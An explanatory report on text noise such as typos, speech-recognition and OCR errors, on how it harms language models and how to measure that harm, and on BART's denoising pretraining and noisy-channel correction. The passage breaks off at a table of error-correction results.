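# Denoising pretraining and noisy text: how models such as BART learn to tolerate errors, what retraining costs, and when to correct the input instead

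## What text noise is and how language models are trained

Text noise is any difference between the text a language model receives and the text its writer or speaker intended. Some of it comes from people, who mistype and misspell, and some from machines that transcribe speech or read scanned pages. Take the sentence "The doctor has one more exam today." Four ordinary processes might turn it into the following. (The sentence is an invention, but the errors follow patterns that researchers have recorded.)

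| Process | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Typing | The doctro has one more exam today. |
| Speech recognition | The doctor has won more exam today. |
| Scanning | The dcctor has onc more exam today. |
| Phonetic spelling by a second-language writer | The doctor has one more eksam today. |

Most people read past all of these. The causes differ, though, and so does what a remedy would have to undo.

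### What each process does to the text

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes four kinds of typing error and traces each to a movement of the hand. In a replacement, the finger hits a neighbouring key instead of the right one; in an insertion, it hits both; in a deletion, it misses the key. In a transposition, two adjacent letters change places, often because the hands fall out of step. "Doctro" is a typical transposition, since a touch typist types the o with the right hand and the r with the left. The result is usually a string that no dictionary contains, but this depends on the writing system. Many people who write Chinese type the sound of a word in Latin letters and pick the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a real character, but the wrong one. Most research on typos has concentrated on English and paid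 little attention to errors of this sort, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out for Japanese.

Speech recognisers make a different kind of error. A recogniser identifies the sounds in a recording and predicts the most probable sequence of words to match them, so its errors are mostly real words that sound like the right ones. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, examined 1,341 errors that a recent open-source recogniser made on the conversation of thirteen young British men. Substitutions of one word or phrase for another made up 59% of the errors, missing words about 37%, and added words 4%. Roughly two thirds of the substitutions sounded at least partly like what the speaker had said. For example, "brakes" became "breaks", and "Gurmukhi", a script used for Punjabi,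 became "good monkey".

The awkward cases are the 26.5% of substitutions that sound like the original and read well but change the meaning. One speaker's "I did look at that" was transcribed as "I didn't look at that". These percentages may not hold for other recordings, because the sample is small, all the speakers had regional accents, and judging whether the meaning has changed is partly subjective. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), which deals with spoken commands to drones, reports the same kind of error in its logs, including "won" for "one", "weight point" for "waypoint" and "Sophie" for "show feed".

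The kind of errors found in scanned text depends largely on the age of the software. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) confuses similar shapes, so a faded e becomes a c. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a model for detecting such errors, named OCRerrcr after a plausible misreading of "OCRerror". Newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image as input and write out its text much as they would any other text. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested both kinds on 175 microfilmed documents, mostly from the Uruguayan dictatorship. The newer systems made fewer errors. On the median document, the best one had a character error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best traditional system. But they also replaced people's names with other names, swapped one country for another and added names to lists, sometimes where the image was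 clearly legible. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) describes a similar difference between a model built only for reading text images and a general vision-language model. As archives adopt the newer systems, scanning noise should look less like "dcctor" and more like speech recognition errors, which read fluently but are wrong.

Phonetic misspellings occur when people spell a word as it sounds to them. "Exam" contains a g sound (roughly "egzam"), which some Tamil speakers shift towards k, giving "eksam". Gupta, Sai and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Phone*, found such shifts by having software transliterate English words into another script and back, then noting which sounds had changed. They generated misspellings from the most common shifts and asked native speakers of each language to judge them. The raters found 47% of the Tamil g-to-k misspellings plausible, and 58% of the Bengali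 v-to-b ones, such as "bery" for "very". For Hindi, the researchers also searched a large crawl of the web and retrieved about 362,000 sentences that seemed to contain one of their misspellings; human checks suggested that roughly 70% of such matches were right. Native English speakers also spell unfamiliar words by ear, which can produce misspellings such as "semetary" for "cemetery", a real example from *LipSpell* (2026).

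Noise in an experiment may be natural, meaning errors that people or machines made and that were collected from real text, or synthetic, meaning errors that a program inserted into clean text. The misspellings Gupta and colleagues generated are synthetic, even though they imitate a real habit. Some researchers insert real misspellings from a list into correct sentences and call the result natural, but Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, prefer to call it "hybrid". They also discuss deliberate spellings, such as a drawn-out "wooow" or a spelling that represents a dialect. This report does not count those as noise, because the writer meant them, though they can cause the same problems for a model.

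### Why one wrong letter matters to a model

Most language models do not take in letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into subword tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Every token has a number, and the model uses the number to look up a vector, a list of values that it learned for that token during training. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, explain where the vocabulary comes from. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single symbols and keeps merging the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words therefore end up as single tokens and rarer ones in pieces. A misspelling is nearly always rare. (A few are not: "teh" is frequent enough on the web that a tokenizer built from web text may well have a token for it.)

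GPT-4o's tokenizer treats "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into two, "doct" and "ro". Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits "doctro" into three, "do", "ct" and "ro". A single extra letter can also change how a word is split. "Capitall" is an old spelling of "capital", and also what a typist gets by hitting the l twice. Most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared split it into "capit" and "all", so instead of the token for "capital", the model gets a fragment and a common word with an unrelated meaning. The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model, splits the same string into "capital" and "l", which leaves the word intact. Whether the model still gets the token for "capital" therefore depends on the tokenizer, not on the error itself.

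The numbers that represent tokens don't encode spelling, so a model has to learn from examples how "doct" and "ro" relate to "doctor". It has to learn such connections even for correctly spelled text. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) counted 22 distinct tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer among variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, a leading space or a neighbouring punctuation mark. They argue that a model can learn that these all spell the same word, but that having to do so makes learning less efficient. When they added information about letters to the token vectors of a small model, its accuracy at counting the letters in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%.

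It is less clear how much of the harm comes from the splitting alone. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split into several tokens, but split words tend to be rare, and rare words may be harder anyway. By contrast, *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was robust when given correctly written Chinese split into single characters. A model can evidently cope with an odd split of correct text. A typo changes the text as well as the split, so *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) treats typos and odd splits of correct text as separate experimental conditions.

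A small result from Altıntaş and colleagues shows the other half of the problem. They trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, identical except for their tokenizers, and gave them easy multiple-choice questions. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the fourteen fail, although "weak" is an ordinary word with a token of its own. Nothing had broken into pieces. Speech-recognition errors are mostly of this type, so a cure for fragmentation would do little for them. (Byte-level models, which read text as raw bytes and for which "doctro" is the same six letters with two exchanged, are one such cure.)

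### Pretraining, fine-tuning and what the model learns to predict

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It is self-supervised, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes as taking the training signal from the text itself rather than from human annotation. For example, the model may have to predict a hidden part of a passage, and the original text supplies the right answer. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model on examples of a particular task, such as reviews that people have labelled positive or negative. Between these two stages, developers may run continued pretraining, which is more training on unlabelled text, typically from the field where the model will work.

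These models use an encoder, a decoder, or both. An encoder turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of vectors. Each vector usually reflects the words on both sides of its token, which suits tasks such as classification. A decoder generates text one token at a time, choosing each token based on what came before. BERT (2018) has only an encoder, and the GPT models have only a decoder. BART uses an encoder to process a whole corrupted passage and a decoder to generate a clean one.

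Decoder-only models learn by next-token prediction. Given the tokens x₁ to xᵢ₋₁, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, it minimises

−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

In next-token prediction, the target is the text as it stands. If a web page contains "doctro", training pushes the model towards predicting "doct" and then "ro". The model gets some practice with noise, since it must also predict the correct words that follow the typo, but the objective never supplies "doctor" as the answer. A reconstruction objective such as BART's does supply it, because the input is a corrupted text and the target is the original.

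### Other things called noise

Sperduti and Moreo observe that language processing researchers use "noise" and "misspelling" more or less interchangeably. In machine learning as a whole, "noise" has at least two other senses, which confuses people searching for evidence that a model is "robust to noise".

Label noise means wrong answers in the training data. A glowing review that an annotator has marked as negative is a noisy example even if every word is spelled correctly. Another kind of noise is junk in the pretraining corpus, such as duplicated boilerplate and formatting debris. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) study this kind in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. In their main experiments, they replaced a share of the training sequences with random tokens and found that a short warm-up on artificial sequences let a one-billion-parameter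 model reach the same final loss with up to 49% less natural text. They measured that loss mainly on clean text, so the result is about how well a model learns from a noisy corpus and gives no reason to expect the finished model to understand a misspelling such as "doctro".

The senses can overlap. A corpus of badly scanned books, for example, is poor training data but also a fair sample of the text a model for historians will receive. The distinction depends on where the errors are when someone measures performance. This report covers errors in the input when a model is used.

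### Train the model, or clean the text?

Users can deal with noisy text by training the model to tolerate errors or by correcting the text before the model receives it. Correction works even when the user cannot change the model's weights. But Sperduti and Moreo argue that it is not a complete solution, because some text has more than one correct form ("labor" and "labour" are both right) and normalising text can erase dialect that a task depends on.

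If a speaker said "did" but the transcript reads "I didn't look at that", neither training nor correction can recover the word from that sentence alone, because nothing in it shows the error. Wider context sometimes makes recovery possible. The drone system maps "Sophie" back to "show feed", which makes sense only because its users are giving commands to drones.

Most leading language models are now decoder-only models trained mainly to predict the next token. This is true even in translation, where encoder-decoder models long dominated. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) credit general-purpose decoder-only models with state-of-the-art translation results. BART, which Facebook researchers published in 2019, is no longer a leading model, but it is the clearest example of denoising pretraining because it was pretrained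 entirely on restoring corrupted text.

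## Measuring the noise and the harm it does to a model

Before retraining a model or putting a spelling corrector in front of it, a team needs to know how many errors its users' text contains, what kinds they are, and how many of the model's answers they make worse. Published averages are a poor substitute because error rates vary several-fold between groups of writers. The first step is therefore to collect a sample of real inputs and have someone correct them by hand.

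### Building a noise profile

A noise profile lists the kinds of error in a body of text and the rate of each. A team can build one by drawing a random sample of user messages, writing down what each writer meant, lining up the two versions and counting the differences by kind. The sample has to be random because a collection of messages that went wrong, such as support complaints, would overstate the noise.

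Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, automated the counting with a program called KaziText. It takes text that annotators have already corrected, much of it essays by language learners, and sorts the corrections into eight kinds: accents, capitals, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and common substitutions such as "a" for "the". It estimates the probability of each kind from how often it occurs, and records how much the error rate varies between sentences. It can then insert errors into clean text at those rates, or scale the rates up or down. The researchers estimated one set of rates for making training data and another, from separate sentences, for making test data.

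The error rates in their corpora ranged from about 5% to 22%:

| Writers | Words and punctuation marks that needed correcting |
|---|---|
| English, native-speaking students | 4.7% |
| Czech, native-speaking students | 5.8% |
| English, second-language learners (three corpora) | 6.6% to 11.7% |
| Czech, web discussions | 15.6% |
| German, second-language learners | 16.8% |
| Czech, second-language learners | 22.1% |

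These counts include grammatical mistakes as well as typos, so they are only a rough guide to, say, search queries.

The sample used to estimate the error rate doesn't have to be huge. If 5% of words are wrong, a sample of 3,000 words gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, assuming that errors are independent. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because a hurried writer makes several errors at once. Measuring rare kinds of error requires a much bigger sample.

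Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. As they raised the share of wrong words towards 30%, performance fell in a roughly straight line, and at a similar pace for groups of writers who made different errors. Putting all the text in lower case was a large exception. It cut the F1 score of a system that finds names in English text, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, from 91.7 to 49.0. A German system fell only from 82.7 to 73.6, because German capitalises all nouns and a capital letter is therefore weaker evidence that a word is a name.

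More recent work also suggests that the kind of error matters. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 school mathematics problems, both clean and with 10% of the words altered. The model solved 95 of the clean problems, 90 when the typos were neighbouring keys, 91 when they imitated scanning errors, and 79 when adjacent letters were swapped. With so few problems, only the last drop clearly exceeds chance. The mixes that Náplava and colleagues compared all contained plenty of ordinary misspellings, which may be why they gave similar results.

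### Rates of error and what they hide

Two standard measures reduce the noise to one number. The word error rate is

(S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the intended text. The character error rate is the same calculation with characters. Either can exceed 100% if the text contains enough insertions. Experimenters who insert typos usually quote a typo rate instead, meaning the share of words that their program altered, which comes to much the same thing as the word error rate.

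The sentence "The doctor has one more exam today." has 35 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Correcting "doctro" to "doctor" takes two character edits, so the character error rate is 2/35, or 5.7%. The rate is the same if the error is instead "won" for "one", "eksam" for "exam", or the scanning errors "dcctor" and "onc" together, because each of these versions also needs two edits. The word error rate is 14.3% for the first three versions and 28.6% for the scanned one, which has two wrong words. A dictionary check would catch "doctro" but miss "won", even though the two errors have the same character and word error rates. An error rate is useful for tracking how much noise there is, but it can't replace the profile.

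### Measuring the loss of accuracy

To measure the harm, run the model twice on the same sample, once on the text as users wrote it and once on the corrected version. Náplava and colleagues did this with 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into a translation website. Their translation system, trained on clean text, scored 50.9 on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. (The score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.) The absolute loss is 7.6 points. The relative degradation is the loss as a share of the clean score:

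(clean − noisy) / clean = (50.9 − 43.3) / 50.9 = 14.9%.

Relative degradation allows comparison between tasks with different scales, but it can make a weak model look robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested models on Bengali tasks with typos in 10% of the words. The OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English and had little ability in Bengali to lose, fell from 20.3 to 19.1, a relative degradation of 5.9%. The Qwen models fell from 38.3 to 31.6, or 17.5%. By this measure OLMo looks three times as robust, but Qwen scored far higher with the typos than OLMo did without them.

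Multiple-choice tests add to the problem because a model that guesses among four options scores about 25% however noisy the text is. If a model scores 30% on clean questions and 29% on noisy ones, its relative degradation is 3.3%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves scores of 5 and 4, which is a 20% drop. It is safest to report the clean score, the noisy score and the chance level so that readers can calculate the degradation either way.

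### How recent models fare

The multilingual study, first released in 2025, covered 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers inserted typos based on each language's keyboard layout into 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, across twelve languages and tasks from reading comprehension to translation. The 10% rate is closest to ordinary writing, judging by the corpora that Náplava and colleagues measured. The table gives the relative degradation at that rate for the versions trained to follow instructions.

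| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The researchers read this as a mild gain in robustness with size, though Qwen doesn't show it. The gain also depends on the measure. The published averages imply that the small Gemma model fell from about 23.8 to 21.5 and the large one from about 61.4 to 59.1, a loss of a little over two points each. Large models still score much higher on noisy text, which matters when choosing a model, but losing a similar number of points is weak evidence that they read misspelled words better.

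The effect of typos differed more clearly between tasks. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed at the 10% typo rate, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell in every model family. Instruction tuning, fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the loss from typos. The tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores fell from around 48 to 33 when 40% of the words contained typos. Adding more worked examples to the prompt left the gap between scores on clean and noisy text almost unchanged.

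Averages over a family of models can hide large differences between them. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models of up to nine billion parameters on intent classification, which means matching a command such as "set an alarm for 7am" to one of a fixed list of purposes. Their robustness test used 500 voice-assistant commands and 60 possible purposes, and focused on the 28 models that got more than 30% right on clean text. Removing punctuation made almost no difference. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average, and typos lowered it by between 1.3 and 25.9 points, depending on the model.

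Accuracy on clean text poorly predicted which models would handle typos well. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean score, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to typos. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started at 62.4% and lost 1.3 points, so the two finished about one point apart. With 500 commands, that gap is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between the losses is too large to dismiss. Ganesh and colleagues don't state what share of words they mistyped, so their figures can't be compared with those from other tests.

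They also found that lowercasing reduced the scores of all 28 models by exactly 0.0 points. Such a uniform result is odd, and may only mean that the commands were already in lower case. Even if the result is sound, it applies only to commands. Lowercasing nearly halved the score of the English name-finding system.

Larger commercial models handle noisy text better, but typos still lower their accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them alongside open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with a heavy setting that gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks with wrong-key typos in 10% of the words.

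| Model | Test | Clean | Noisy | Loss in points | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Romanou and colleagues | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Romanou and colleagues | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Romanou and colleagues | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Zhu and colleagues | 90.8% | 81.5% | 9.3 | 10.2% |
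| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Zhu and colleagues | 90.5% | 75.8% | 14.7 | 16.2% |

GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B lost the same number of points, but the loss was a much larger share of Llama's score. The two tests used different questions and different typo programs, so we can't conclude from them that GPT-5.4 is more fragile than Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have overtaken all of these.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps a model handle typos and similar errors. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning turned on, but they used only 100 questions per benchmark, and chance could account for part of the five-point gap. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its average loss across typos, missing small words and extra spaces shrank only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

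The damage also doesn't always grow in proportion to the noise. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at a typo level of 5%, and to 68.8% when three quarters of the words contained a typo. More than half of the drop had therefore occurred at the 5% level. A team can't estimate the damage at its own typo rate by scaling down a result from a much higher one, so it has to test at the rate in its noise profile.

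Noise may also change which model to choose. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each benchmark before and after altering the prompts. A single type of alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases, though typos were only one of the many types tested.

### When the answer matters

A small drop in a benchmark score shows little about who gets a wrong answer, or how wrong it is. Medicine is an obvious place to look, since patients type messages in a hurry. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It used a language model to retell multiple-choice clinical questions in the voices of patients, and checked that the medical facts were preserved. Clinical language models were less accurate on the retold versions. But a patient's own wording isn't text noise, because the patient meant to write it, and the retellings came from a machine.

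An earlier benchmark paper, *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), is more optimistic. It describes large models as surprisingly robust to informal language, and cites ChatGPT's ability to connect "pins and needles" with the medical term paraesthesia. In law, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that models will serve people without lawyers much worse than benchmarks suggest, partly because of typos. It bases this prediction on general research into noisy prompts rather than on measurements with legal questions.

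The best clue to when noise harms a model comes from school mathematics. Zhu and colleagues took problems that four open models had solved and swapped adjacent characters in 10% of the words. When a swap hit a number, the model's answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it did not. In a second experiment, errors placed in the relevant part of a problem lowered scores by 21 points, while errors in an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered them by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

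A misspelled word is usually recognisable as an error, and the rest of the sentence often helps to restore it. Swapping two digits, however, produces another valid number, so if a patient types "51 mg" for "15 mg", the model receives a clear question about the wrong dose. Where mistakes could have serious consequences, the noise profile should count errors in doses, dates, amounts and negations separately, however rare they are. As with the "did" that a recogniser turned into "didn't", nothing in the text shows the error, so the remedy may be to ask the user to confirm the figure.

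These cases also complicate the measurement, because if a typo program changes the numbers in a problem and the examiner keeps the old answer key, some answers marked wrong are correct for the altered problem. The multilingual study avoided this by leaving numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words. Romanou and colleagues protected equations, then had people and a language model check whether the altered questions could still be answered. The language model flagged five of 2,400 as unanswerable.

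### Common measuring errors

A program that inserts typos picks its targets at random, so a different random seed produces a different test. Náplava and colleagues ran every experiment with five seeds and reported the spread. Ganesh and colleagues used one, and they warn that the best model's 1.3-point loss comes from a single run. How much the seed matters depends mostly on the size of the test. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies errors in the letters that make up Korean syllables, rebuilt its whole benchmark with two extra seeds. The mean moved by at most 0.07 points, and the widest spread in any single condition was 0.57. A test with a hundred questions will be less stable, but running it with a few more seeds takes very little extra computation.

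Another error is to put noise in the instructions as well as the question. A prompt for a benchmark often contains a description of the task, a list of permitted answers and markers that tell the scoring program where to look. If typos damage those, the model may understand the question and still fail. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, the typos go only into the problem itself, and for programming tasks only into the plain-language description of what the code should do. The results of Romanou and colleagues show why. When they altered whole programming prompts, scores nearly collapsed, because models copied the damage into their code: "number" became "numbe r", and the program would not run. That is a real failure, but it has little to do with whether the model understood the request. (If users do mistype their instructions, as people who talk to chatbots certainly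 do, this deserves a test of its own.)

The last common error is to rely on synthetic noise alone. The multilingual study compared three kinds of typo in mathematics problems given to one Gemma model: random letter changes, typos from the study's own keyboard-based program, and real misspellings taken from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted into clean text.

| Share of words with typos | Random changes | Keyboard-based program | Wikipedia misspellings |
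|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

At 10%, the keyboard program gave nearly the same score as the real misspellings, while random changes made the model look worse than it was. At 70%, the keyboard program did far less harm than the real misspellings, although the Wikipedia list also includes some words replaced by others with a different meaning, which typing slips would not explain. Keyboard-based typos seem a fair substitute for human ones at realistic rates, at least for this model and task.

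Even the Wikipedia errors are what Sperduti and Moreo call hybrid noise. A program set their positions in the text, so the test doesn't reproduce how errors cluster in hurried messages or on difficult words. The hand-corrected sample keeps those patterns because it pairs each message with what its writer meant. A few hundred pairs may be too few to rank similar models, but they are enough to show whether a synthetic test badly overestimates or underestimates the harm.

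## How a model is trained to reconstruct corrupted text

A few hundred hand-corrected messages are not nearly enough to train a large model. Denoising pretraining avoids this shortage because a program can make a training pair from any document by damaging a copy of it. Lewis, Liu and colleagues pretrained a whole model this way in *BART* (2019).

### One training step

Each step of BART's pretraining goes as follows.

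1. Draw a document x from the training corpus.
2. Corrupt it with a noising function to get x′. The function is random, so write q(x′ | x) for the probability that it turns x into x′.
3. Run x′ through the encoder.
4. Have the decoder predict the original document one token at a time. To predict the token xₜ, it uses the encoder's vectors and the original tokens that come before xₜ.
5. Adjust the weights of both parts to reduce

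−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x′).

This is the loss for next-token prediction, except that the model also receives x′ as input. If the decoder gives the right token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. During training, the decoder always gets the true earlier tokens instead of its own predictions, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the ones after it.

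Noise is useful for training only if it changes the text without destroying all the information in it. If x′ contained no information about the original, BART would be an ordinary language model, as Lewis and colleagues point out. If x′ were identical to the original, the model could reach a loss near zero by copying its input, and would learn very little.

### Five ways to damage a text

Lewis and colleagues tried five noising functions. The table shows what each one does to "The doctor has one more exam today. She will call tomorrow." For simplicity, each word and each full stop counts as one token, and □ stands for the mask symbol.

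| Noising function | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | Replaces random tokens with masks | The doctor has □ more exam today. She □ call tomorrow. |
| Token deletion | Removes random tokens | The doctor has more exam today. She call tomorrow. |
| Text infilling | Replaces each chosen span with one mask | The doctor □ today. She will □ call tomorrow. |
| Sentence permutation | Shuffles the sentences | She will call tomorrow. The doctor has one more exam today. |
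| Document rotation | Starts the text at a random token and moves what came before it to the end | exam today. She will call tomorrow. The doctor has one more |

In text infilling, the program draws the length of each span from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3. Spans of two or three tokens are the most common, at 22% each, and about 8% of spans have six tokens or more. Another 5% have a length of zero, so the program inserts a mask where nothing is missing, as it did before "call" in the table. The model must therefore work out how many tokens each mask stands for, as well as which ones.

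The infilling example hides four of the 13 tokens, close to the 30% that Lewis and colleagues masked when training their full-size model. They combined infilling with sentence permutation, so the model would have received something like "She will □ call tomorrow. The doctor □ today."

None of the five functions introduces spelling errors. Deletion comes closest, because it can remove one piece of a word that the tokenizer has split.

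### Which noise worked best

Lewis and colleagues compared the functions by pretraining a smaller BART with each one, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and then fine-tuning every model on the same tasks. They also trained a plain left-to-right language model of similar size. The table gives the results for five of their six tasks. In SQuAD, the model must find the passage that answers a question, and in MNLI it must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Higher scores are better on both. The other columns give perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

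| Pretraining | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) | XSum summaries | CNN/DailyMail summaries | ELI5 long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 90.4 | 84.1 | 7.08 | 6.10 | 25.05 |
| Token deletion | 90.4 | 84.1 | 6.90 | 5.87 | 24.61 |
| Text infilling | 90.8 | 84.0 | 6.61 | 5.83 | 24.26 |
| Sentence permutation | 85.4 | 81.5 | 10.93 | 7.89 | 41.87 |
| Document rotation | 77.2 | 75.3 | 17.14 | 10.59 | 53.69 |
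| Infilling and permutation | 90.8 | 83.8 | 6.62 | 5.41 | 24.17 |
| Plain language model | 76.7 | 80.1 | 7.00 | 6.56 | 21.40 |

Infilling and deletion did well on every test except ELI5. Rotation and permutation did badly on their own, probably because they leave the sentences almost whole. Once the model has found where the text begins, or which sentence comes next, it can copy the rest. Adding permutation to infilling clearly helped only on the CNN/DailyMail summaries. Lewis and colleagues kept permutation for the full-size model because they hoped a larger network would learn more from it.

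The plain language model did best on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need answers of about a paragraph. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely determines the output. Even so, their full-size BART beat the best earlier system on ELI5.

All of these scores come from tasks with no typos or recognition errors added to the test inputs, so the table ranks the noising functions by how well they prepare a model for clean text. It is not evidence that infilling is the best preparation for text with errors such as "doctro".

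### What a perfect reconstructor would learn

Probability theory gives a better idea of what to expect. Adding up the token losses gives −log p(x | x′) for the whole document. Averaged over all training pairs, this splits into two parts:

average loss = H(x | x′) + D.

H(x | x′) is the uncertainty about the original that remains after seeing the corrupted text, and no model can reduce it. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of originals and the model's, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a model that has learned the true p(x | x′), which by Bayes' rule is

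p(x | x′) ∝ p(x) · q(x′ | x).

*Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and colleagues, 2013) sets out this result for both discrete data, such as text, and continuous data. The term p(x) is the probability of the original text, which amounts to knowledge of the language. The term q(x′ | x) is the probability that the noising function turns that text into the corrupted version x′.

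Suppose a model receives "I got a letter form the bank." Based on the context alone, the probability is 0.99 for "from" and 0.01 for "form". But the input contains "form", so the model also has to account for how often "from" is corrupted to "form". Assume for simplicity that the noise turns each word into the other equally often and otherwise leaves both unchanged.

| How often "from" becomes "form" | Weight of "from" | Weight of "form" | Probability that the writer meant "from" |
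|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 | 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 | 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999 | 0.01 |

The language is the same in every row, so the change in error rate alone reverses the answer. A model trained on text where the swap is rare will leave "form" unchanged, which is correct unless the input comes from careless typists, who make the swap more often.

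BART's noise is a more extreme case. Infilling and permutation never turn one word into another, so q("form" | "from") is zero and the posterior for "from" is zero too. A perfect BART would therefore copy "form". It would also copy "doctro", since a visible "doctro" could only have come from an original that contained it. The real BART may change a visible word that fits badly, but its training penalises it for doing so. BART does learn to predict missing words from their surroundings. That knowledge of language is just as useful when the noise changes, but its knowledge of the error process applies only to the noise it trained on.

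Spelling correctors have relied on the same formula since about 1990. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) applies it to the phrase "two of thew". "Thew" is a real but very rare word meaning muscular strength. If people mistype one word in 20, the intended word is about 35 times more likely to be "the" than "thew". Jurafsky and Martin warn that a lower error rate could change the answer. With their numbers, "thew" would be the likelier word once typos fell to about one word in 670.

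Jurafsky and Martin cite studies suggesting that 25% to 40% of spelling errors produce a real word. When an error produces a non-word instead, the model needs to allow for the error, but its estimate of the error rate can be far off. If the chance that a writer really meant "doctro" is one in a billion, a model that puts the chance of that typo at only one in a million will still favor "doctor" by about a thousand to one.

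### A mask shows where the damage is

To repair a text, a model has to find the damage and work out what was there before. A mask shows where the damage is and implies that the unmasked words are correct, so the model can rely on them. In a sentence with a typo, such as "I got a letter form the bank", nothing marks the error. Any word could be wrong, including "letter" and "bank", and the model can't assume that the sentence contains an error.

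BART's five corruption functions differ in how much they reveal about the original text. Token masking shows the position and size of a gap, while infilling shows only its position. Deletion hides both, which makes it the closest of the five to a real error, although the remaining words are still correct.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising based Sequence-to-Sequence Pre-training for Text Generation*, pretrained a model on corrupted text. Their program deleted about 15% of the words, replaced about 15% with random ones and moved some to nearby positions, but used no masks. "The fox jumps over the lazy dog." might become "fox fly over the dog lazy." They then tested the model on correcting 1,312 sentences written by learners of English, a task that looks almost the same as its pretraining. They compared it with a model trained only on about 1.2 million pairs of learners' sentences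 and their corrections, and with one trained both ways.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 19.2 | 31.7 | 20.9 |
| Corrected sentences only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 54.0 |
| Reconstruction, then corrected sentences | 70.1 | 36.9 | 59.4 |

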